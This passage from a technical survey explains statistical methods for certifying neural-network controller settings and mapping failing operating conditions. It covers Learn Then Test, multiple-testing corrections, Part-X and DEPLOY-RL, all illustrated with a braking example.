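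For losses without such structure, Angelopoulos and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) both restrict the choice to a finite list of settings. The risk of choosing a bad setting then grows with the length of the list. Suppose every setting fails in 10% of runs, independently of the others, except the last, which never fails. With 100 runs and a target of 5%, the rule accepts a setting with up to 4 failures, so each bad setting has a 2.4% chance of passing. The expected failure rate after the choice is 2.1% with 10 bad settings, 5.1% with 30, and 9.1% with 100, because at least one bad setting is then very likely to pass.

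Aldirawi and colleagues bound this effect. For m settings and n independent runs, the expected loss is at most α + D, where

D = B·√(log(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2·√(2n·log(2m))).

Doubling the list from 100 to 200 settings raises D only from 0.056 to 0.061 at 1,000 runs. The dependence on √(log(m)/n) is unavoidable for this selection rule, since some distributions produce an excess of that order. The last setting on the list must have an average loss of at most α, so the tester needs one setting already known to meet that limit. A mode that drives at walking pace might qualify, but the largest braking margin would not.

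With ten settings and 1,000 runs, D is 4.5 percentage points, so a 2% target yields a guarantee of only 6.5%. Angelopoulos's version adds 6.7 points. The tester can aim for α − D instead of α, but with a 2% target, α − D is positive only with more than about 5,100 runs per setting. The bound is loose here because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of the loss and ignores its variance, which is small when failures are rare. Aldirawi and colleagues also develop a version that uses the variance. Both guarantees are averages over the test series a tester might have run, so a particular series can still produce a bad choice.

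### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a set of hypothesis tests. The method has four steps:

1. Fix a finite list of settings λ₁, …, λₘ, a target α and an error probability δ before the test runs.
2. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that it is unsafe, so that its failure rate is above α.
3. Compute a p-value for each setting from its runs. A p-value is valid if, for an unsafe setting, it falls to u or below with probability at most u, for every u between 0 and 1.
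4. Apply a correction for multiple tests that keeps the probability of rejecting any true null hypothesis at or below δ. The settings whose null hypotheses it rejects form the certified set.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the certified set has a failure rate of at most α. The designer can use the same test results to choose any setting from the set, such as the one with the smallest margin or the gentlest braking. The method doesn't require a setting that is known to be safe, because the certified set can be empty.

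For pass/fail outcomes, the p-value comes from the binomial distribution. If a setting failed in k of n runs, its p-value is the probability of k or fewer failures when the failure rate is exactly α. This is the sum in the Clopper-Pearson equation with α in place of p. The p-value is valid because k or fewer failures would be even less likely if the true rate were above α.

For losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, the paper uses the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value, the smaller of

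exp(−n·h) and e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈n·R̂⌉).

The constant e is about 2.718, Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n independent runs that each fail with probability α, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The term h is a·log(a/α) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − α)), where a is the smaller of R̂ and α.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which certifies a setting if its p-value is at most δ/m. Suppose u of the m settings are unsafe. Each unsafe setting has a probability of at most δ/m of passing its test, so the probability that at least one passes is at most u·δ/m, which is at most δ. This bound holds whether the failure rate rises, falls or oscillates along the list, because the proof doesn't involve comparing settings. The p-values don't have to be independent either, so the tester can simulate the same 1,000 roads with every margin, as long as the roads are independent draws.

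### The ten margins

At a failure rate of exactly 2%, a setting has on average 20 failures in 1,000 runs. The binomial formula gives these p-values for the counts near the cut-offs:

| Failures in 1,000 runs | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value (%) | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 1.02 | 2.04 | 3.76 | 6.42 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among ten settings, so each p-value must be at most 0.5%. That allows at most 9 failures per setting and certifies settings 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. The method needs no special treatment for the gap at settings 4 and 5.

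A single test at the 5% level would allow 12 failures. Applying that cut-off to all ten settings would also pass setting 8, but the guarantee would no longer hold. If all ten settings had a failure rate just above 2% and the tester drew separate roads for each, the probability that at least one would fail 12 times or fewer is 32%. With Bonferroni's cut-off of 9, it is 4.6%.

A setting without a certificate may still be safe. Setting 9 failed in 1.9% of its runs, which is below the target but too close to it for 1,000 runs to show that the true failure rate is also below it. Even a setting with a true failure rate of 1%, half the target, has only a 46% chance of staying within the limit of 9 failures.

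The choice of p-value also affects which settings are certified. The Hoeffding-Bentkus formula is valid for pass/fail counts, but its extra factor of e lowers Bonferroni's cut-off from 9 failures to 7, so setting 6 would no longer be certified. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the exact binomial p-value when the loss is pass/fail.

### Corrections and test order

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the 5%. The tester fixes an order in advance, tests each setting at the full 5%, and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. This also works without monotonicity, as Haroon and Fleming prove for their data-selection method. The procedure can certify an unsafe setting only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most 5%.

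Starting from setting 1, the procedure allows up to 12 failures per setting and certifies settings 1, 2 and 3. It stops at setting 4, which has 31 failures, so it never reaches settings 6 and 7. Starting from setting 10, it stops at once and certifies nothing. A poor order reduces power, the chance of certifying settings that are safe, but it does not raise the risk of a false certificate.

The order must not depend on the test results. Sorting the settings by their observed failures and then testing each at 5% is equivalent to testing them all at 5% with no correction.

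A compromise is to start testing at several settings and divide the error probability among the starts. Starting at settings 1 and 6 gives each test 2.5%, which allows 11 failures. The first sequence certifies settings 1 to 3, and the second certifies settings 6 to 8 before stopping at setting 9. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend several starts when neighbouring settings behave alike but nobody knows where the good ones are.

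Holm's correction starts with Bonferroni's threshold and loosens it at each step. It compares the smallest p-value with δ/m, the next smallest with δ/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. To see why this is valid, suppose u settings are unsafe. When Holm's method reaches the first of them, it has certified only safe settings, so its threshold is at most δ/u. The probability that any of the u unsafe settings has a p-value that small is at most δ.

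*Multiple testing* (2026) calls Holm's method uniformly more powerful than Bonferroni's, since it certifies everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more. It certifies nothing more in the braking example, because the threshold after five certificates is 1% and 10 failures give a p-value of 1.02%, so the cut-off stays at 9. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) found a similarly small effect when certifying policies that suppress false alarms in intensive care. Holm's method enlarged the certified set in 108 of 432 cases, but it never changed whether an acceptable policy existed, and it improved false-alarm suppression by at most 0.87 percentage points. Hochberg's procedure is more powerful than Holm's, but it requires the p-values to be positively dependent, which the ICU paper had not established for its policies.

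Graphical testing includes fixed-sequence testing as a special case. Each setting starts with a share of the 5%, and when a setting is certified, its share passes to other settings along arrows that the tester drew beforehand. If each setting starts with 0.5% and its whole share passes to the setting with the next larger margin, setting 8 has 1.5% when the procedure reaches it, which is its own share plus those of settings 6 and 7. At 1.5%, the test allows at most 10 failures, and setting 8 had 11, so it is not certified.

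| Correction | Error probability per test (%) | Failures allowed | Certified settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.5 | 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Holm | 0.5 to 1 | 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Graphical, shares passed to the next margin | 0.5 to 2 | 9 or 10 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Fixed sequence from setting 1 | 5 | 12 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Fixed sequence from setting 10 | 5 | 12 | none |
| Fixed sequences from settings 1 and 6 | 2.5 | 11 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 |

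The last row looks best partly because setting 6 happened to be a good place to start. If the sequences had started at settings 1 and 5, the second would have stopped immediately.

Haroon and Fleming compared three of these corrections on a problem where a good testing order was available. In their method, the setting is the safety score that a recorded run must exceed. They tested twelve thresholds from the strictest down, using 200 labelled runs, a target of 25% unsafe runs and an error probability of 10%. On one navigation task, fixed-sequence testing issued a certificate in 65% of 2,000 repeated draws per trained scorer, while Bonferroni and Holm did so in 30%. On a walking robot, the figures were 51% and 30%. None of the three exceeded the permitted rate of false certificates. The strictest threshold kept only 15% of the recordings, so the first test used about 30 of the 200 labels.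 With so few labels, dividing the error probability by twelve makes a certificate much harder to obtain.

Fixed-sequence testing can also save simulation runs, an advantage that arises only in a closed loop. One labelled data set can score every threshold on a classifier's output, but each braking margin needs its own simulations because changing the margin changes the network's later inputs. With fixed-sequence testing, the tester can wait to simulate a margin until the previous one is certified. Starting from setting 1, the procedure stops after 4,000 runs, whereas Bonferroni needs all 10,000.

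### When a certificate is probably wrong

The 5% limits how often a test series ends with a false certificate, but the share of certificates that are false can be higher. If all ten margins were unsafe, at most 5% of test series would produce a certificate, but all of those certificates would be false.

Haroon and Fleming observed this. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, where the strictest selection was still too contaminated, the procedure issued 25 certificates in 6,000 draws, and all 25 were false. On a navigation task it issued 283, all false. The guarantee held in both cases because fewer than 5% of all draws produced a false certificate. On the task where 65% of draws produced a certificate, only 7% of the certificates were false.

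The share of issued certificates that are false is at most δ divided by the probability of issuing any certificate. A tester who expects a certificate in half of all test series can therefore limit that share to 10% with δ = 5%. If pilot runs suggest that no setting has a failure rate well below the target, any certificate is worth checking with a second, independent series of runs.

### STL verdicts and robustness as the loss

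Learn Then Test can use the exact STL verdict directly as a pass/fail loss, whose average is the failure rate. As before, a robustness of exactly zero should count as a failure.

Each requirement can have its own target. The designer might want crashes in at most 1% of runs and stops more than 6 m from the obstacle in at most 5%. A setting is unsafe if it misses either target, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the larger of its two p-values is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the setting is unsafe. This p-value needs no further correction for the number of requirements.

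The loss can also reflect how badly a run fails. It has to stay within a known range, so the tester clips the robustness. One choice is a loss that is 0 for every passing run and rises with the size of the violation, reaching 1 at 5 m. Suppose each of setting 4's 31 failures was a violation of 1 m, with a loss of 0.2. The average loss is then 0.62% and the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value is 0.13%, so the tester can use Bonferroni to certify the setting for an average loss of 2%, although it fails in 3.1% of runs. The certificate is correct because it concerns average severity, but a regulator could easily mistake the 2% for a limit on the failure rate.

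Another possible loss equals 1 for every violation and falls gradually to 0 as the robustness rises from 0 to 0.5 m. This loss is never below the pass/fail loss, so certifying that its average is at most 2% also bounds the failure rate by 2%. It is stricter than the pass/fail loss because it also penalises narrow passes, but it favours settings that pass with a margin. Both clipped losses have the same scale problem as robustness, so the tester should choose the units and clipping points before seeing the results.

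The existing experiments don't test this combination. The papers on conformal risk control and Learn Then Test use images, medical costs and similar prediction tasks, and Haroon and Fleming use a limit on accumulated cost. Two other papers each contain part of the combination. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) scores a controller with adjustable parameters by the STL robustness of its run from a given starting state, and a clipped loss can be computed from that score. *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (2021) learns a model that predicts a robustness measure from the test conditions and uses it to choose informative experiments. Learn Then Test could therefore be used to certify controller settings by their STL verdicts. The theorem guarantees that this is valid if the runs are independent, but none of these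 papers shows how many settings it would certify in practice.

### Between and beyond the listed settings

The certificate covers only the settings on the list. Margins of 1.5 m and 2 m are certified, but 1.75 m is not, and the component could fail in a narrow range between 1.5 m and 2 m. The easy remedy is to deploy a margin from the list.

A designer who needs a continuous range has to assume something about the margins between the listed ones. One option is to assume that, on every road, the robustness changes by at most 1 m per metre of margin. Each margin in the range is within 0.25 m of a listed one, so any run that fails at an unlisted margin has a robustness of at most 0.25 m at the nearest listed one. The tester can therefore certify the listed margins by counting every run with a robustness of 0.25 m or less as a failure. If two neighbouring listed margins both pass this stricter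 test, every margin between them has a failure rate of at most 2%. The assumption is doubtful for the car in this example, because a small change in margin can determine whether the network loses the obstacle.

When several settings are tested at once, the number of simulations is a bigger problem than the Bonferroni correction. Ten values each for a margin, a confidence threshold and a feedback gain make 1,000 combinations. The Bonferroni cut-off falls from 9 failures to 4, which is strict but achievable, but simulating 1,000 roads for every combination takes a million runs.

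Pilot runs can shorten the list. The tester might simulate 50 roads for each of the 1,000 combinations, keep the ten most promising, and test those on 1,000 fresh roads each. This takes 60,000 runs, and the correction needs to cover only ten settings, because the fresh runs weren't used to select them. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the same idea to learn a test order for an object detector with three thresholds. They used one part of the data to pick a path through the combinations and the other part for fixed-sequence testing along it.

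At its extreme, this approach tests a single setting. With the 10,000 runs of the braking example, the designer could use 500 on each margin, pick the best, and run it on 5,000 fresh roads. That final test needs no correction and allows 83 failures, or 1.66%, compared with 0.9% under Bonferroni. A margin with a true failure rate of 1% would almost certainly pass. But the designer then has only one certified margin, with no alternative if it brakes too harshly. Pilot runs therefore suit a designer who already knows what makes a setting preferable. A certified set is more useful if the designer still has to weigh comfort or speed against other goals.

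### Runs that depend on one another

All these p-values assume independent runs from a fixed distribution. A fleet's records don't satisfy this, since a wet morning produces many similar runs in a row and the weather changes with the season. *StreamLTT* (Xu and Lu, 2026) adapts Learn Then Test to such sequences by certifying a setting's "average predictable risk" instead of its ordinary failure rate. This is the average, over the sequence, of the setting's probability of failure just before each decision, given everything observed so far. For independent runs from one distribution, it equals the ordinary failure rate.

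The difference between each outcome and its predicted probability averages zero given the past. These differences therefore form a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game, and standard bounds apply even though the outcomes depend on one another. For losses between 0 and 1 and N runs, one valid p-value is

p = exp(−2N·(α − R̂)²) if R̂ is below α, and 1 otherwise.

A second version divides the difference between R̂ and α by an estimate of its actual variability. It is more powerful but valid only as N grows without limit. Either p-value works with any of the corrections above that allow dependent tests.

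Xu and Lu tried both versions on seven forecasting data sets covering electricity, traffic and weather, with seven kinds of error for each data set and targets of 5% or 10%. The variance-based version had a false-certificate rate of 9.0%, within the permitted 10%. The riskiest setting it certified was on average 0.9 percentage points below the target, versus 3.0 for the ordinary method. The first version came within 1.2 points of the target and almost never issued a false certificate.

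Neither version would work well on the braking example as it stands. With a 2% target and 1,000 runs, the first gives a p-value of 45% even if no run fails, and it needs about 6,600 runs per margin without a failure to meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.5%. The second is too lenient. If it uses the observed failure rate as its estimate for every run, 11 failures give a p-value of 0.3%, so it would certify setting 8. The exact p-value for independent runs is 2.0%. The two values differ because the second version uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable with so few failures.

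A more basic obstacle is that a car on the road drives with only one margin at a time, whereas a forecast error can be scored under every candidate policy from one record. To compare ten margins on the same sequence of days, a tester would have to replay the recorded conditions in a simulator. The certificate would also describe only the average risk over the recorded sequence, so the failure rate could still be higher in a new season.

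## Mapping which operating conditions fail

A network can meet a 1% limit on its failure rate and still crash the car every time on certain roads. The network with the faulty band does this at frictions between 0.460 and 0.466. To find such a band, a tester needs a map that labels each part of the friction range as passing, failing or undecided. The tester can run only finitely many tests, so labeling the frictions between them requires an assumption about how robustness changes with friction.

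### Covering the range with a slope limit

The simplest assumption is a Lipschitz bound, meaning that the robustness changes by at most L per unit of the operating condition. Suppose L is 10 and a test has a robustness of 0.2. The robustness can't fall below zero within 0.2/10 = 0.02 of the tested value, so this test rules out failures in an interval of length 0.04. If every test has a robustness of at least 0.2, then 25 evenly spaced tests rule out failures over a range of length 1.

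Covering five parameters, each scaled to length 1, takes 25⁵ tests, or about 9.8 million. That count assumes the limit of 10 applies to the largest change in any single parameter. If it applies to straight-line distance, each test covers a smaller cube and the number rises to about 550 million. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) compares such grids with the scenario approach. For a deterministic system, a grid gives certainty instead of a confidence level, but it typically needs more samples. Both methods mainly suit simulators.

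Negative scores work the same way, so if a test scores −4, every condition within 0.4 of it also fails. Each test classifies only the conditions near it, so the failures can lie in any number of separate regions. Conditions near a boundary between passing and failing remain undecided, because scores there approach zero and each test covers a smaller interval.

Tests can be further apart where the margin is large. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use this to check a neural barrier function, the kind of safety proof described earlier for monotone systems, together with a learned controller. To show that the loop never leaves the set where the barrier function h is at most zero, they allow a distance between any state and its nearest sample of up to

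(δ + (1 − α)·|h|) / (L_h · L_f).

Here δ is the margin by which the samples satisfy the barrier condition, α is the condition's decay rate, and L_h and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of h and of one step of the closed loop. With δ = 0.1, α = 0.1, L_h = 1 and L_f = 2, the distance is 0.05 at the edge of the safe set and 0.5 where h is −1. In five dimensions, making the distance ten times larger means that 1/100,000 as many samples cover the same volume.

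### Why the slope limit is hard to know

All these calculations need a trustworthy L. For the network alone, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard and that the upper bounds that scale best are often much too high. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even approximating the constant of a three-layer ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

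A closed loop is harder still to bound, because each run passes through the network and the plant hundreds of times. Multiplying the steps' Lipschitz constants gives a valid bound, but with the 2,900-fold growth from the earlier gradient example, a score of 0.2 guarantees a pass only within a radius of 0.00007 around the tested condition.

The alternative is to estimate L from tests. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method based on extreme value theory:

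1. Draw n pairs of recorded transitions and compute the slope between the two members of each pair.
2. Keep the largest slope, and repeat the draw m times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has an upper limit, to the m largest slopes and take its limit as the estimate of L.

The slopes in the sample are only lower bounds on L, and the fitted limit is an extrapolation from them. In the braking example, the car stops exactly 2 m short of the obstacle wherever the network's estimate is right. A hundred random tests have a 37% chance of missing the band between 0.460 and 0.466. If they miss it, all the scores are 2, so the slopes and the estimate of L are zero. A single test would then appear to cover the whole range, including the band.

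If the network's estimate jumps at the edge of a band, no finite L exists. A neural network's output is usually continuous, however. If the final gap falls from 2.0 m to −5.3 m over a friction interval of 0.001 at the edge of the original band at 0.35, L is about 7,300 metres per unit of friction, and a test with a score of 2 covers a radius of 0.00027. Covering a range of 0.6 at this spacing takes about 1,100 tests, which is practical for one parameter, but three parameters with similar slopes would take over a billion.

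When the system's equations are known, an engineer doesn't have to rely on sampling alone. In *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) first search for system parameters that satisfy an STL formula on sampled starting states. They then check the formula on the set of all reachable states, as the proof tools described earlier do. This check needs the equations, so it isn't possible with a black-box simulator.

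### Predicting the score between tests

Gaussian-process level-set estimation replaces the fixed slope limit with a statistical model. A Gaussian process treats the unknown scores as random values that are strongly correlated at nearby conditions and weakly correlated at distant ones. With a single test that scored y, the model predicts

μ + r·(y − μ), with standard deviation τ·√(1 − r²), where r = exp(−θ·distance²).

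The constants μ and τ are the mean and spread assumed before any test, and θ sets how fast the correlation fades. In one example, μ = 1, τ = 1 and θ = 100, and the car scores 2 at a friction of 0.7.

- At 0.65, r is 0.78 and the prediction is 1.78 with a standard deviation of 0.63. The 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 3.0, so the model labels this friction as passing.
- At 0.6, r is 0.37 and the prediction is 1.37 with a standard deviation of 0.93. The interval runs from −0.45 to 3.2, so the label is undecided.

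The algorithm computes such an interval at every point of a dense grid, labels the points whose interval lies entirely above or below zero, and runs the next test at an undecided point. It then refits the model and repeats. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) attributes this use of intervals to Gotovos and colleagues in 2013. The paper's own method labels each point by the predicted score alone, so no point is left undecided. These labels are enough to estimate the boundary, but a tester who wants a certificate also needs to know which labels are doubtful.

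*Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) measures confidence in a label as the difference between the probability that the score is above the threshold and the probability that it is below. At a friction of 0.6, this difference is 0.86. Always testing where this confidence is lowest may leave the search stuck at points whose score is almost exactly zero, even after the model has estimated that score precisely. A useful rule for choosing the next test therefore also has to favor points where the model is uncertain of the score.

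*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) points out that the method requires a continuous score and that the model's uncertainty depends only on where the tests are, not on their scores. Suppose the car scores 2 at frictions of 0.45 and 0.47. With the constants above, the model predicts a score between 1.98 and 2.03 at 0.463, where the car actually overshoots by 1.7 m. The interval is narrow because the assumed correlation rules out such a sudden drop, and no test has contradicted that assumption.

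### How Part-X divides the range

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, use many local models instead of one global model. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Treat the whole box of operating conditions as one subregion. Run tests at well-spread points in it and fit a Gaussian process to those tests.
2. Add tests where the model expects the largest improvement on the lowest score found so far.
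3. Evaluate the model at thousands of random points in the subregion, which needs no simulation. Find the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit of the predicted scores.
4. Label the subregion as passing if the lowest limit is above zero, as failing if the highest is below zero, and as undecided otherwise.
5. Cut each undecided subregion into equal parts along a randomly chosen parameter and repeat the steps in each part, unless it has reached a minimum size.
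6. Keep sending some tests to the labelled subregions, mostly to those where the model gives failures the highest probability. Withdraw a label if the updated model no longer supports it.

The algorithm ends when it has labelled every subregion or used up its budget. It estimates the failing volume as the share of the box where a chosen quantile of the models' predicted score is below zero. A cautious tester can instead add up the volumes of the failing and undecided subregions.

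With the original braking network, the car crashes at friction values between 0.35 and 0.5. The first cut splits the friction range into 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8, and the car passes throughout the upper half. The second cut splits the lower half at 0.35, which separates the passing roads from the failing ones, so the failing volume is 25% of the full range. Here the cuts fall on the edges of the failing band, but usually they don't, and small undecided boxes remain along each edge.

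The method can handle separate failure regions because it labels each subregion individually. The score can also jump between pieces of the box, since Pedrielli and colleagues assume only that these pieces have positive volume and that the score is smooth within each one. However, their error analysis assumes that the constants of the Gaussian process are known and that the first tests in a subregion produce a model that passes cross-validation.

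These assumptions matter when the failing band is narrow. With 20 initial tests, one in each twentieth of the friction range, the chance of missing the band between 0.460 and 0.466 is 80%. If the tests miss it, all 20 scores are 2. Part-X estimates the spread τ from the scores, so its estimate is zero and it labels the whole range as passing with complete confidence. The score is smooth inside the band and on each side of it, as the assumption requires, but the band is too narrow for 20 tests to detect reliably.

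The formal error bound offers little help at practical budgets. For a subregion with n tests it is

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2·ln n + 1)/n,

where α is the significance level and p is a probability that comes from the model. Even in the most favourable case, p = 1, 40 tests at a 5% level give an error of up to 28%. Reducing that to 1% takes about 1,900 tests in a single subregion. The bound also treats the tests as a random sample, although the algorithm chooses many of them deliberately.

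### An aircraft test where the estimate works

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 whose control system must keep it from hitting the ground for 15 s. The operating conditions are the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles, and the researchers varied the starting altitude. They ran Part-X 50 times at each altitude, with 5,000 tests per run, and compared the results with those of 250,000 random tests.

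| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random runs that found a crash | Estimated failing volume (per million) | Upper limit (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 | 702 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | 12 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none given |

At 2,300 ft, random testing gives an estimate of 679 per million, close to Part-X's 687. At 2,338.5 ft, no run found a crash, but the upper limit stayed above zero, as it should in a cautious estimate. Pedrielli and colleagues treat an interval that contains zero as inconclusive and let the engineer decide whether to accept the remaining risk or continue testing.

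The limits are based on the spread between the 50 runs, so they don't account for an error that all the runs share. The same paper includes a mathematical test function whose failing set has several separate pieces. Part-X estimated the failing share at about 17.65%, with a standard error below 0.0001 percentage points. Random sampling, which the paper describes as using 150,000 samples, gave an estimate of 17.03%. A sample of that size has a standard error of only about 0.1 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

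### Checking the 2026 bounds against known failures

In the 2026 falsification competition, Part-X was the only tool to give statistical bounds on the failing volume. Khandait and colleagues report these bounds at 95% confidence but do not analyse them in depth. Their results for uniform random testing allow a rough check of the bounds. When inputs have the fixed format, the failing volume equals the chance that a uniformly drawn input fails. Dividing the number of failures found by the number of random tests gives an estimate of this chance, with each unsuccessful trial counted as 1,500 tests.

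The check uses five requirements:

- CC4 concerns five cars in a row. At every moment in the first 65 s, a 5-second stretch in which the last two cars are at least 8 apart must begin within the next 30 s.
- CCx requires every pair of neighbouring cars to stay more than 7.5 apart for 50 s.
- AT52 requires an automatic transmission that has just shifted into second gear to stay there for 2.5 s.
- AT6b is the requirement from the search section that limits the car's speed to 50 for 8 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm.
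- NN is the requirement for the neural magnet controller, at its standard tolerance.

| Requirement | Failing volume implied by random testing | Part-X trials that found a failure | Part-X lower and upper limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC4 | none found, so at most 0.02% | 0 of 10 | 0 and 0 |
| CCx | about 0.07% | 10 of 10 | 0 and 0 |
| AT52 | about 1.3% | 10 of 10 | 0 and 0 |
| AT6b | about 0.2% | 10 of 10 | 3.4% and 19.7% |
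| NN | about 0.4% | 10 of 10 | 0 and 13.6% |

For CC4, Part-X found no failures and gave an upper limit of zero for the failing volume. But CRLFal and ForeSee each found failing runs in 8 of 10 trials with the same input format, and the independent checker confirmed them. For CCx and AT52, the failing runs Part-X found contradict its upper limit of zero. If robustness varies smoothly around an input where it is negative, as Part-X assumes, all sufficiently similar inputs also fail, so the failing volume can't be zero.

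Rounding might explain the zero reported for CC4. The smallest positive limits in the competition's table are 2.70E-05 and 3.60E-05. Their final zeros suggest that someone rounded the values to six decimal places before printing them, in which case any volume below half a millionth would appear as zero. CC4 could have a volume that small because its input has 40 numbers, 20 each for throttle and brake. If a failure needs ten of these numbers to each fall in a particular fifth of its range, about one input in 10 million fails.

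Part-X's model is the likelier cause of the other two zeros, because neither rounding nor a tiny volume can explain them. A volume of 0.07% would appear as 7.00E-04, and AT52's volume is larger. Part-X had 2,000 tests and used at least 20 for each new subregion, which allows at most 100 subregions. Halving each of CCx's 40 input ranges once would produce about a trillion. Each local model for CCx therefore covers an enormous region with very few tests. A failing test lowers the predicted score only nearby, and the random points at which Part-X evaluates the model will almost never fall there. For AT52, gear changes make the score jump, probably in more places than the subregions can separate.

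The way Part-X computes the limits may hide this error. If the 2026 limits come from the spread between repeated runs, as they did in 2021, then ten runs that each estimate a volume of zero give an upper limit of exactly zero, even if every run found a failure.

The limits can also be too high. If at least 3.4% of inputs violated AT6b, random testing would find a violation within about 29 tests on average, but it needed 472. The limits for two similar speed requirements are also too high. Counting doubtful points as failing could cause this. Only the magnet's interval contains the value from random testing, and that interval is wide. These limits therefore can't support a certificate, although the subregions may still show an engineer where to look for faults.

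### Testing a mapped region afresh

A tester can use a map without trusting the model that produced it. They take a passing region predicted by the model, fix its boundaries, and then do fresh random runs within it. From those runs, they can bound the region's failure rate with the binomial formula, as with settings chosen from pilot runs.

On the map for the original braking network, the network appears to pass in two regions, where friction is below 0.35 or above 0.5. The tester drives 300 random roads in each region and sees no failures. Dividing the 5% error probability between the regions gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure probability in each, with 95% confidence that both bounds hold. The certificate can then exclude friction between 0.35 and 0.5, and the car can slow down or hand over control when it detects a road in that range.

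The fresh runs can also reveal errors in the map. If Part-X labelled the whole range as passing and missed the failing band between 0.460 and 0.466, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 300 fresh runs landed in the band. If one did, the tester would have to redraw the map and sample new runs. A region that passes this check can still contain a narrow failing band, but the bound limits the share of the region it can occupy.

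### From a map to a release decision

A designer who only has to decide whether to release a controller can map some operating conditions less precisely than others. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) concentrates tests where they are most likely to affect that decision. It studies controllers trained by reinforcement learning for a simulated paper mill and for the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical-plant benchmark. The operating conditions include sensor noise and, for the paper mill, control delay and drift.

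Each test gives a score that combines constraint violations, tail risk and recovery time, and a score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A controller is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions drawn from a stated operating distribution. A Gaussian process predicts the score, and the next test is the condition with the highest value of

−|predicted score − 0.8| + β·uncertainty + γ·w,

where w is how much more common the condition is in operation than under uniform sampling. The first term favours conditions near the boundary, the second favours unexplored ones and the third favours common ones.

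Jang and colleagues scale the first two quantities but let w go up to 5. During the search, γ rises from 0.5 towards 2. With β = 2, the frequency term can reach 10, while the uncertainty term stays around 2 or less. A common condition far from the boundary can therefore rank above a rare one on the boundary.

After the search, a small neural network turns a summary of the results into a risk score p between 0 and 1. A separate set of 500 controllers with known labels provides a correction q. For each of them, the error is 1 − p if the controller is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and q is the 451st smallest error. The rule for a new controller is:

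- Deploy it if p + q is at most 0.05.
- Reject it if p is above 0.05.
- Abstain otherwise, and run a conventional controller instead.

Averaged over the two plants, 4.4% of the controllers DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best baseline in the main comparison. DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision on 88.6% of controllers. A second comparison includes ordinary level-set estimation and adjusts every method to decide 85% of cases. In that comparison, 4.8% of the controllers DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, with 152 simulations per controller, compared with 7.2% for level-set estimation, with 185. DEPLOY-RL's improvement over level-set estimation, its closest competitor, is therefore smaller than its improvement over the best baseline in the main comparison.

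Jang and colleagues prove that the probability that a new controller is both approved and unsafe is at most 10%. An approved controller has p ≤ 0.05 − q, so if it is unsafe, its error 1 − p is at least 0.95 + q, which exceeds q. By the usual ranking argument of conformal prediction, a new error exceeds q with probability at most 10%.

Suppose the rule examines 1,000 controllers and approves 200, of which 90 are unsafe. Only 9% of all the controllers are both approved and unsafe, which is within the guaranteed 10%, but 45% of the approved controllers are unsafe. As with false certificates for component settings, the limit on this second share is 10% divided by the probability of approval. The 88.6% can't be used as that probability because it includes rejections. The 4.4% is therefore a measurement on these two plants and isn't guaranteed.

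If at most 10% of all controllers are unsafe, even a rule that approves everything meets the guarantee. If more are unsafe, approvals depend on the risk network being almost perfect. The rule approves nothing when q is above 0.05, which happens if 50 or more of the 500 calibration controllers are unsafe but have a risk score below 0.95.

The guarantee also averages over a population of controllers, and the new controller has to come from that same population. Training many controllers and submitting the best one breaks this condition, as does a change in the operating distribution. With a 30% mismatch, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe rose to 19.4%, or to 9.2% with continual recalibration.

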